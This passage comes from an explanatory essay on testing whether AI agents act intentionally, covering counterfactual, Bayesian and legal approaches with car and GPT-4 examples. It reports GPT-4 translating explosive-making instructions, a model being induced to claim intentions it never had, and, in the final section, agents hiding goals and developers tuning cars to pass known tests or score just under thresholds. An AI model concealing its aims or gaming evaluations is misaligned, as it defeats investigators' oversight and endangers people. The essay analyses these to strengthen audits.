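Ward and colleagues keep the first step and replace the second. They object that the best possible outcome may be one the agent can't influence. In their example, a recommender system earns a reward when a user keeps watching, and sometimes a user falls asleep with the app still running. If that is the best outcome for the recommender, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that it intends the user to watch only when they fall asleep, although it can't put anyone to sleep.

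The replacement considers each *setting*, meaning each way that the random factors could turn out. An agent following policy $\pi$ intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if three conditions hold:

1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes $Y$, each with its own set of settings, and the setting in question is among them.
2. If the outcomes in $Y$ were sure to occur in those settings as they do under $\pi$, some alternative policy would be at least as good for the agent as $\pi$.
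3. Neither $Y$ nor any of the sets of settings could be smaller without breaking the second condition.

If the user is asleep, the app keeps running whatever the recommender shows. Guaranteeing the outcome in that setting changes nothing, so the third condition excludes that setting. More generally, Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

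This makes the result depend on luck in a way that the quotient does not. Suppose that fast driving leads to a hit when a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.4, and slow driving when it is below 0.05. When the number is below 0.05, the pedestrian gets hit at either speed. So when the rammer drives fast and hits someone, the probability that it intentionally caused the hit is $0.35/0.4$, or seven in eight. In the remaining cases, the rammer had the same aim, but the collision would have happened anyway. The answer also depends on the causal model, as it does for any question about a single run.

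An investigator rarely knows an agent's utilities or its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. Let $\Gamma(M)$ be the policy that the agent adopts in environment $M$, and $M_Y$ the same environment with the outcomes in $Y$ guaranteed in the chosen settings. The agent behaviourally intends those outcomes if

$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_Y),$$

again with nothing unnecessary in $Y$ or the settings. In short, the investigator guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does.

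The two versions agree under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it adopts a best policy after every change to the environment, and it must keep its original policy over an alternative only when the original is strictly better. To see why, suppose the agent switches policy once the outcome is guaranteed but did not subjectively intend to cause it. Then its old policy is still strictly better than the new one, so an optimal agent would not have switched. Conversely, if the agent did intend the outcome, some alternative is at least as good as the original policy once the outcome is guaranteed. The agent switches to a better alternative because it is optimal, and to an equally good one because of the second assumption.

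Trained agents can violate both assumptions. A network that behaves erratically in unfamiliar situations will change its policy after almost any intervention, so it would count as intending almost anything.

### When the agent no longer cares

The second assumption causes a problem in the rammer's case. Suppose the rammer gets utility 1 from hitting the pedestrian, and the courier gets utility 1 from arriving early, which requires driving fast. To apply the test, the investigator arranges for the pedestrian to be hit in exactly the cases where fast driving would have hit them, whatever the car does.

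| Car and situation | Utility of driving fast | Utility of driving slowly |
|---|---|---|
| rammer, ordinary street | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| rammer, same hits guaranteed | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| courier, ordinary street | 1 | 0 |
| courier, same hits guaranteed | 1 | 0 |

The courier keeps driving fast, so it did not intend the collision. The rammer is now indifferent between driving fast and driving slowly. That is enough for intention under the subjective definition, because driving slowly is now at least as good as driving fast. But an indifferent car may keep driving fast because it was never trained to slow down. The investigator would then see both cars drive fast and wrongly conclude that the rammer did not intend the collision.

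A small penalty for driving fast solves the problem. If driving fast uses fuel worth 0.01, the rammer gets 0.39 from driving fast and 0.40 from driving slowly, so it slows down. The courier gets 0.99 from driving fast and 0 from driving slowly, so it still drives fast. The penalty must be one the car already responds to. The investigator could check this on an empty street by offering the car two equally quick routes and seeing whether it takes the one that uses less fuel.

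Guaranteeing a collision is also hard to arrange, because the car must be able to tell that the outcome no longer depends on it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) describes an earlier definition, by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, that rules the outcome out instead. Putting the pedestrian behind a solid barrier would do this and be much easier, but the rammer would be indifferent there too, scoring 0 at either speed.

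In both versions, the car has no influence over the collision, so agency is zero and the intention quotient is undefined. The two tests therefore use opposite kinds of situation. For a car, I think the side lane is the safer test when the investigator can name the rival aims, because each car then has a positive reason for what it does. The guarantee test is more useful when nobody knows what else the agent might have wanted.

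### Early demonstrations

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when it could get the coin immediately, so it intended to get the coin.

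This case has the same structure as the courier and the rammer. In the first agent's training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end required the same actions, and moving the coin made those actions differ. The demonstration is incomplete because the minimality condition requires checking every smaller set of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues could not do. It does show that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour.

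The researchers also tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued when the user said "apple" instead.

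The definition gave a less convincing result for a translation request. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the definition gives the wrong answer. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence shifted its priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user.

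On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. To help show this, the researchers could have added a control sentence that named C-4 without implying that the user knew how to make it. If GPT-4 had refused that request as well, its refusal would not have been evidence of what it had been trying to achieve. The same precaution applies to a car, which may slow down in reaction to the barrier that the investigator adds to protect the pedestrian.

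These were single exchanges with a now outdated model. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) turned Ward and colleagues' definition into benchmarks and concluded that language models can consistently intend helpful and harmless outcomes, as well as outcomes that are useful as steps towards others. Using many scenarios reduces the risk that a chance change of wording will look like a change of policy, but the problem with the translation remains, because every scenario could contain the same unintended hint.

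### Foreseen side effects

Even if the guarantee test shows that a collision was a side effect, the agent may have been nearly certain that it would happen. Many legal systems treat such side effects almost as severely as aims. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) translates the legal categories of intent into terms that could apply to software. *Direct intent* covers what an agent acts to achieve, and *oblique intent* covers side effects that it knows are virtually certain.

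The standard example is a person who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. They would be just as happy if the passengers survived, but they know that the explosion will kill them. In England and Wales, a jury may find the intention needed for murder if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant realised it. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have adopted at least in part, has a similar category for people who act "knowingly".

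Ashton's formal version has two alternative conditions. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if, for some threshold $C$ close to 1,

$$P(\text{side effect} \mid \text{action}) > C \quad \text{or} \quad P(\text{side effect} \mid \text{action and intended outcome}) > C.$$

The second condition covers unreliable plans. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, and the first condition fails. But the bomber gets the insurance only if the bomb explodes, and in that case the passengers die. This meets the second condition, so the low chance of an explosion does not excuse the bomber.

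Neither condition uses the agent's utilities, and a model checker can compute both probabilities. For the courier, the first is 0.4. If arriving early does not make a hit any more likely, the second is also 0.4. A hit is then far from certain, so the courier has no oblique intent. It may still be reckless, but a mid-range quotient can't reliably show that. Suppose instead that the only quick route leads through a crowd, where driving fast hits somebody with probability 0.99. The courier would still ignore the pedestrian in the side lane and score 0, but it would obliquely intend the collision in the crowd, provided that it could foresee that collision. A low score in the side lane is therefore evidence only about what the courier was aiming for.

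A collision can also be a means to an end, which the law counts as directly intended. Ashton cites a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. A court still found that he had intended to corrupt a public official. A car that knocks people over only when they block its way would similarly be using the collision as a means. It too would ignore the pedestrian in the side lane. To detect it, the investigator could compare how the car treats a pedestrian who blocks its lane with how it treats one who stands just beside the lane and is equally easy to hit.

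Whether something counts as a means can depend on how finely the model describes it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, whoever diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, they intend the death too. An investigator makes a similar choice when deciding whether the event set includes all collisions or only those that cause injury.

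The agency threshold can miss intent when the intended outcome is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that the shot will probably miss still intends to kill. Ashton argues that any definition of intent must allow for this, because otherwise people could go unpunished for attempts that were unlikely to succeed. Suppose the shot hits with probability 0.02 and every alternative with probability 0. The quotient is 1 but agency is only 0.02, so the MDP test returns no finding. Traces in which the target is closer would add agency if the assassin would also fire from there.

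Under Ashton's definition, an agent with no identifiable explicit aim directly intends a result if it could foresee that result and another available action was less likely to cause it. By this standard, the courier directly intends to hit the pedestrian, because it could have driven slowly. Nearly every driver would also directly intend to hit someone, because staying home would have made a collision less likely. Ashton acknowledges that a car trying to satisfy such a rule might never leave the garage, and says that the rule would need balancing against the car's main task. The intention quotient draws finer distinctions, but the courier example shows that it also infers an aim from a dangerous choice.

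### Mistaken beliefs

People usually intend things under some description of the world, and that description can be wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, and also Ward and colleagues, use a well-known philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill him in that way.

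An MDP describes the world as it is, not as the agent represents it, so it can't capture such mistakes. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car whose vision system confuses 30 and 80 on speed-limit signs, so it accelerates to 80 in a 30 km/h zone. If the event is breaking the speed limit, the car will have a high quotient there, even though it is trying to drive at the limit.

Cano Córdoba accepts this as an inherent limitation but replies that the score is still useful, because the car speeds systematically rather than by accident or in a few rare failures. To other road users, its behaviour is functionally equivalent to that of a car that speeds on purpose.

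The reply is right that a child crossing a 30 km/h street is no safer because a speeding car has misread the sign. But whether that car is functionally equivalent to one that aims to speed depends on the situations in which we compare them. Where the limit is 50, the misreading car drives at 50 and the car that aims to speed goes faster. The misreading car's quotient is 1 in the 30 zone and 0 in the 50 zone, while the other car's is 1 in both, so the investigator again has to look at the separate scores.

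A car that aims to speed only in 30 km/h zones would be harder to tell apart from the car that misreads the signs. The investigator could cover the signs and send the limit to both cars through their digital maps. If a car then drives at 30, it was misreading the signs, but if it still drives at 80, misreading doesn't explain its speed.

So the two cars count as equivalent only until somebody finds a situation in which they behave differently, and counterfactual traces are a good way to look for one. If a thorough search finds none, Cano Córdoba's reply becomes much stronger. An investigator who examines only the 30 km/h zone has not yet established functional intention, whatever use a court might make of it. The difference also matters for repairs, because one car needs a better sign reader and the other needs a different objective.

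The manufacturer can still be to blame if the behaviour was a mistake. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base intention on the agent's own beliefs, but they allow blame to depend on the beliefs it ought to have had. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it is dangerous for people with heart conditions. The doctor did not intend to harm the patient but is to blame for not knowing the risk. A manufacturer that never tested whether its car could tell 30 from 80 would be in much the same position.

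### Evidence from inside the agent

Sometimes the investigator can look for the mistake directly in the software's records. This isn't possible with a person, and Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. If the car's log contains the speed limit that its vision system read, a single line may be enough to show whether the car took the limit to be 80.

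In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) analyse how a planner reached its decision. A planner that solves an MDP computes its policy from the current state, the rewards and the transition probabilities. The researchers represent this computation as a structural causal model and look for the variables whose values caused the chosen action. Their algorithm, MeanRESP, can search any of these kinds of variable, whereas many earlier methods could consider only one, such as the rewards.

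The investigator could separate the courier from the rammer without moving the pedestrian by setting the reward for a collision to zero and recomputing the plan. The rammer would no longer have a reason to drive fast, but the courier still would. A tie is possible here too, so a small fuel cost would again help. For the misreading car, the analysis would identify the stored speed limit as a cause of the acceleration.

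The method works best for agents that plan with an explicit model. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning usually stores no separate reward or transition probabilities that an investigator could change. MeanRESP can still analyse such a network's inputs, but this only shows which features of the situation influenced the action and doesn't establish its purpose. Nashed and colleagues' two user studies measured which explanations people preferred, and these may not be the correct ones.

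Language models can also answer questions about their own intentions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model typically answered, correctly, that it had not. But when the researchers used concept injection, which adds the internal activity associated with a concept to the model's processing, the model could accept the planted word as its own. The answers therefore depend partly on the model's internal state and are more informative than a guess based on the text alone, but a model can sincerely claim an intention it never had.

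## What the scores are worth as evidence

An intention quotient of 0.85 means that the agent's probability of bringing the event about is 85% of the way from the lowest to the highest among the comparison policies. The quotient is not the probability that the agent intended the event. Two cars that follow the same policy get the same quotient, even if one belongs to a delivery fleet and the other to somebody who had threatened to run people over. Anyone estimating the chance of an intended collision would treat those cars very differently. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "incomplete evidence" of intentional behaviour.

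### Turning behaviour into a probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation, which the quotient leaves out. The investigator lists the possible explanations and gives each a prior, its probability before considering the behaviour. They then multiply each prior by the chance of the observed behaviour under that explanation. Rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the posteriors, the updated probabilities.

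Suppose 1% of the cars that might be involved are rammers, 19% are reckless and 80% are careful. The car under investigation drove on in the recorded trace, where the road was so slippery that even careful cars often do. It also drives on in a counterfactual trace with a dry road. The table starts with 10,000 imaginary cars and keeps only those that behave like this one. All the numbers are invented.

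| | Rammers | Reckless cars | Careful cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars at the start | 100 | 1,900 | 8,000 |
| Chance of driving on in the recorded trace | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cars left | 90 | 1,520 | 4,800 |
| Chance of driving on in the counterfactual trace | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Cars left | 81 | 608 | 96 |
| Posterior | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

After the recorded trace alone, the car is still 75% likely to be careful. The counterfactual trace nearly rules that out, but recklessness, rather than ramming, is now the most likely explanation. The car did what a rammer would do in both traces, but reckless cars were 19 times as common as rammers to begin with, and they also drive on fairly often.

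The posterior probability of ramming depends heavily on the prior. It would be about 0.1% if one car in 10,000 were a rammer, and 74% if one in five were. The quotient doesn't depend on the prior, which helps when the parties can't agree on one but is a disadvantage when there is good evidence for one.

That evidence might come from the agent's past. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) uses repeated observations of an agent to estimate how often it pursues each goal. An investigator could use a fleet's logs the same way, but would have to leave out the collision under investigation to avoid counting it twice. The prior should also describe cars that have been in such a collision, since cars that ram deliberately will be more common among them than among all cars on the road.

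Multiplying the chances assumes that, for a given kind of car, the traces are independent evidence. If the investigator adds four near-copies of the first dry-road trace and the car drives on in all of them, the same calculation raises the posterior for ramming from 10% to 77%. But if 0.4 means that 40% of reckless cars drive on when the road is dry, a reckless car that does so once will do so in every near-copy, and the four new traces should leave the posterior unchanged. The 20 altered traces in the published case study all keep the recorded positions and speeds, so they may be worth only a few independent observations.

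A single trace is much stronger evidence when the rival explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose the pedestrian is in a side lane, and 90% of cars trying to ram the pedestrian would swerve towards them, as would 5% of reckless cars and 1% of careful ones. If this car swerves, the posterior probability that it is trying to ram the pedestrian rises from 10% to 70%.

### Comparing goals instead of policies

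Researchers in goal recognition, who infer what an agent is trying to do from a partial record of its actions, have worked with such probabilities for years. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, start with a list of possible goals and a prior for each. For each goal $G$, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions $O$, with cost $c(G, O)$, and the cheapest plan that does not, with cost $c(G, \bar O)$. The difference determines how well the goal predicts the observations:

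$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\bar O \mid G)} = e^{-\beta\,[\,c(G,O)\, -\, c(G,\bar O)\,]}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly agents prefer low-cost plans. In one example, an agent wanders across a grid with six possible destinations. After six steps, reaching destination A by the route taken so far would cost about 3.2 more than reaching it by a route that departs from that one. For destination C, the difference is only about 0.8. With equal priors and $\beta = 1$, C is about seven and a half times as likely as A. With $\beta = 0.1$, which describes a much more careless agent, C is only 1.14 times as likely. An investigator who uses this method therefore has to justify $\beta$ as well as the priors.

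The researchers' 2009 version accepted a goal only if some optimal plan for it contained the observed actions. That would have ruled out all six destinations, because the agent never took a shortest path. The intention test changed in the same way, from "equal to the maximum" to "close to the maximum".

The remaining difference between the two methods is that in Ramírez and Geffner's, a goal has to predict the behaviour better than the other possible goals do. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally takes one step up, and the possible goals are directly above it, up and to the left, and up and to the right. The step is on a shortest path to all three. But every shortest path to the goal directly above starts with a step up, while a shortest path to either of the others could start with a sideways step. Ramírez and Geffner's formula therefore favours the goal directly above. The intention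 quotient can't take this difference into account because it considers only one goal at a time.

In tests with equal priors, the method worked well. In one set of problems, an agent stacked six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When Ramírez and Geffner used an exact planner, the true word was always among the words ranked most likely. On average, six words tied for first place when the program received a tenth of the actions, and 1.1 when it received all of them. But the actions came from optimal plans, their outcomes involved no chance, and the true goal was always on the list of candidates. An investigator of a real collision can't count on any of these conditions. In an MDP, the natural replacement for the optimal plan is the best policy for each candidate goal, with some allowance for error.

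Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, infer an agent's desires and the norms it follows along with its intentions. Their program generates an agent with randomly chosen desires and norms, computes what that agent would do, and discards it if the action differs from the one observed. The remaining agents approximate the posterior, as the surviving cars do in the table above.

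In these examples, somebody diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track. If the diversion kills two strangers to save one, observers infer that the person wanted to kill the two. If the one saved was the person's brother, the same action suggests only that they put family first. If the diversion instead kills the brother to save two strangers, the person may value all lives equally or may have wanted the brother dead. Another known motive can make a sinister one less likely. For a car, the developers' files may reveal such a motive. Proof that the developers rewarded speed makes recklessness a better explanation for driving on.

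### Auditing a stated purpose

Privacy law already restricts the purposes for which some information may be used. For example, a hospital employee in the United States may use medical records for treatment but not for gossip. Tschantz, Datta and Wing test compliance in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012) by comparing logged actions with what an agent planning only for the permitted purpose would do in an MDP.

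Their 2011 technical report, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, gives the example of a physician who sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that the physician owns. The hospital allows this for treatment, but not for profit. In the model, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis with probability 0.9. If it isn't, the practice's special test provides one with probability 0.8. A diagnosis has a reward of 12, which shrinks the longer the diagnosis takes.

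If the log shows that the physician made a referral despite a clear X-ray, the auditor has found a violation. The referral only delayed the diagnosis, so no optimal plan for treatment includes it. If the X-ray was unclear, the referral was the right treatment, and the audit is inconclusive because the physician may still have made it for the money. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". Their audit can rule out a purpose, but they consider it practically impossible to prove that somebody acted for the permitted purpose.

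They also write that the same strategy is optimal for treatment and for profit, which is wrong under the rewards they give. The physician earns 9 for a referral whether or not the X-ray is clear, so one who cared only about profit would also refer patients with clear X-rays. A physician who cared about treatment would not, but the two behave the same way in the logged case because the X-ray wasn't clear. An auditor would have to wait for a human physician to see a clear X-ray, but an investigator can run that case on software immediately, which is the main advantage of counterfactual traces over an audit of logs.

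The audit is too strict. An honest physician who orders one unnecessary test has departed from the optimal plan and counts as a violator. The intention quotient allows for such lapses, but it cannot rule out a purpose with certainty, as the audit can. Both methods also assume that the agent's model is the same as the auditor's. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) partly addresses this problem by using partially observable MDPs instead.

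### How people judge the same things

If a jury hears these scores, it matters how people combine intention with other facts. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg showed people animations of a simple game. A red character tries to reach a star before time runs out, and a blue character, which can move boxes, intends to help or hinder the red one.

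In the first experiment, 200 participants in four groups of 50 watched 30 scenes each. One group judged what blue intended, another whether red would have succeeded without blue, a third how much effort blue put in, and the last how responsible blue was for the outcome. The researchers then tried to predict the average responsibility ratings from the other groups' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

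| Predictor of responsibility | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| intention and counterfactual | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| counterfactual only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| visible features, such as steps taken | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The second experiment, with 150 participants and 24 scenes, used characters that reason about each other, so blue could pretend to help. Intention mattered more than the counterfactual in the first experiment but less in the second. A point on the intention scale added 0.69 to the responsibility rating in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, while a point on the counterfactual scale added 0.25 and then 0.55. These are averages, and individuals differed. The combined model was the best fit for 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility in the first experiment, but for 14 of 50 in the second.

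A separate program, which inferred blue's intention by Bayes' rule in an MDP, closely matched people's intention ratings, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.94. This supports the Bayesian approach as a description of how people judge intention. The researchers didn't test the intention quotient, so we don't know whether it would match people's ratings as well.

Any evidence given to a court about the agent's intention should also cover whether its choice made a difference, because people use both in judging an agent. Wu and colleagues tested for a difference by removing the blue character altogether, but for a collision the agent should again be compared with a careful driver.

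In their third experiment, some of the 100 participants saw blue hinder red in exactly the same way twice. They were more divided about blue's intention than people who saw only the second round. The researchers call this puzzling. The result suggests that showing a jury more of the same traces may not bring agreement.

### Thresholds and standards of proof

Cano Córdoba's thesis ties the strictness of the test's thresholds to the standard of proof. But a standard of proof is how sure the court must be that a claim is true, which in most civil cases means more likely than not. The thresholds set how close the agent must have come to the maximum.

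To connect a score to a legal standard, somebody has to measure how often each kind of car passes the threshold. Suppose that 90% of rammers score at least 0.75, but so do 5% of other cars. If one investigated car in 100 is a rammer, then among 10,000 cars there are 90 correct findings of intention and 495 wrong ones. Only 15% of the findings are correct, which fails even the civil standard. Now suppose that a threshold of 0.95 catches 60% of rammers and only 0.1% of other cars. About 86% of the findings are then correct, but the test misses 40% of rammers. No one has published such error rates for the intention test, so we can't yet match the case study's 0.75 to any legal standard.

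Error rates are also a reason to fix the threshold before scoring. They describe a rule applied in the same way to every case, so they no longer hold if someone picks the threshold after seeing the score.

What a claimant has to prove matters as much as the standard of proof. In the table of 10,000 cars, the probability of ramming is 10%, but the probability that the car was at least reckless is 88%. On this evidence, a claimant would probably win if they had to prove only recklessness, but would lose if they had to prove intention.

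### Whether the law needs the agent's intention

Judson and colleagues, who include a law professor, argue that whether an agent's behaviour was intentional will matter in law. They quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes: "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". The law nearly always punishes an intended harm at least as severely as the same harm done unintentionally. Courts can't replay a person's thoughts, so they decide after the event whether the facts are consistent with purposeful behaviour. They could do the same for a program.

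On this view, responsibility for the harm falls on the controller, meaning whoever programmed, sold, owned or deployed the agent. Judson and colleagues compare this with an employer's responsibility for staff, since a controller has to design or train its software to work without causing harm, just as a business has to train its employees to do so. The charge would then be that the controller released an agent whose behaviour is consistent with a purposeful attempt to harm.

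By contrast, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that current AI programs do not have intentions as people do. If liability depended on intention, they argue, those who use such programs could escape liability. They would instead apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, strict liability, or a presumption that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions. In practice, these standards would bind the people and companies behind the program.

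This is the stronger position for claiming compensation. The injured pedestrian needs to show that the car drove worse than a reasonable car would have, and the probabilities from the MDP can help to show that without establishing what the car was aiming to do. The pedestrian also doesn't have to distinguish a car that was trying to hit someone from one that was rushing to make a delivery.

The reply is that functional intention is itself an objective standard, because it depends only on behaviour. It also captures a difference that reasonable care and a presumption about foreseeable results both miss. Two cars can be equally dangerous on the recorded street, though only one would swerve at someone in a side lane. That difference matters when deciding whether to take the rest of the fleet off the road and how severely to punish. The other objective standards can therefore be used to decide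 whether the controller pays, and intention to help decide what happens beyond that.

A finding about the agent does not establish what its makers intended, since training may not produce what they wanted. Judson and colleagues leave open whether intent in both the controller and the agent should count as worse than intent in one, and how to treat an apparent intent that comes from a software fault and contradicts the controller's documents. The investigator should therefore present the scores together with the reward files, the test reports and any earlier incidents. This fits Cano Córdoba's thesis, which classifies the method as a way to make an AI system's behaviour more transparent as well as to support accountability.

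### Hidden goals and tuned scores

An agent may also hide its goal. In the second experiment by Wu and colleagues, blue sometimes walked up to a box and picked it up as if to clear the way, then left it where it was. Participants usually saw through this, but they watched each scene to the end. If a recording stops while an agent is still waiting for its chance, it won't show the behaviour that would reveal the agent's goal.

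If the investigator has the agent's complete policy, it is harder for the agent to disguise its intentions. The quotient depends on everything the agent would do from a state onwards, so a car can't lower its score in that state without becoming less likely to hit someone. But it can restrict its attacks to rare conditions. Suppose a car scores 0.1 on 98 traces and 1 on the other two, both set at night on an empty street. If agency is the same throughout, its average is 0.12, and the test finds its behaviour non-intentional.

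The investigator should therefore look at the highest scores as well as the average. Two bad traces in 100 are weak evidence on their own, since a careful car with a 2% chance of driving on would produce two on average. The investigator should then generate new traces under the conditions in which the bad ones occurred. Bad traces should recur if the car rams deliberately, whereas they should mostly disappear if the first two were a careful car's lapses.

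Some hidden motives leave no trace. If a physician always makes exactly the referrals that good treatment requires, an investigator cannot detect an interest in the fees from logs or counterfactual cases. Tschantz and colleagues accept this, because such a physician is at least doing the right things, though for the wrong reasons. The same goes for a car that behaves safely in every situation it could meet, but an investigator can check only some of those situations.

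Developers can exploit that limit by training a car to brake in the situations that investigators are known to use. The thresholds and the rule for generating traces should be public, but the particular traces should stay secret until the developer has handed over the final software. A third party can hold the random seed until then.

Secrecy doesn't help against a developer who aims for a score just under the threshold. Where the probability of hitting the pedestrian can range from 0 to 0.9, a car with a quotient of 0.70 hits the pedestrian 63% of the time, yet the result of the intention test is "not enough evidence". A court could easily fault this car by comparing it with a reasonable driver, but would have no grounds to do so if it considered only intention.
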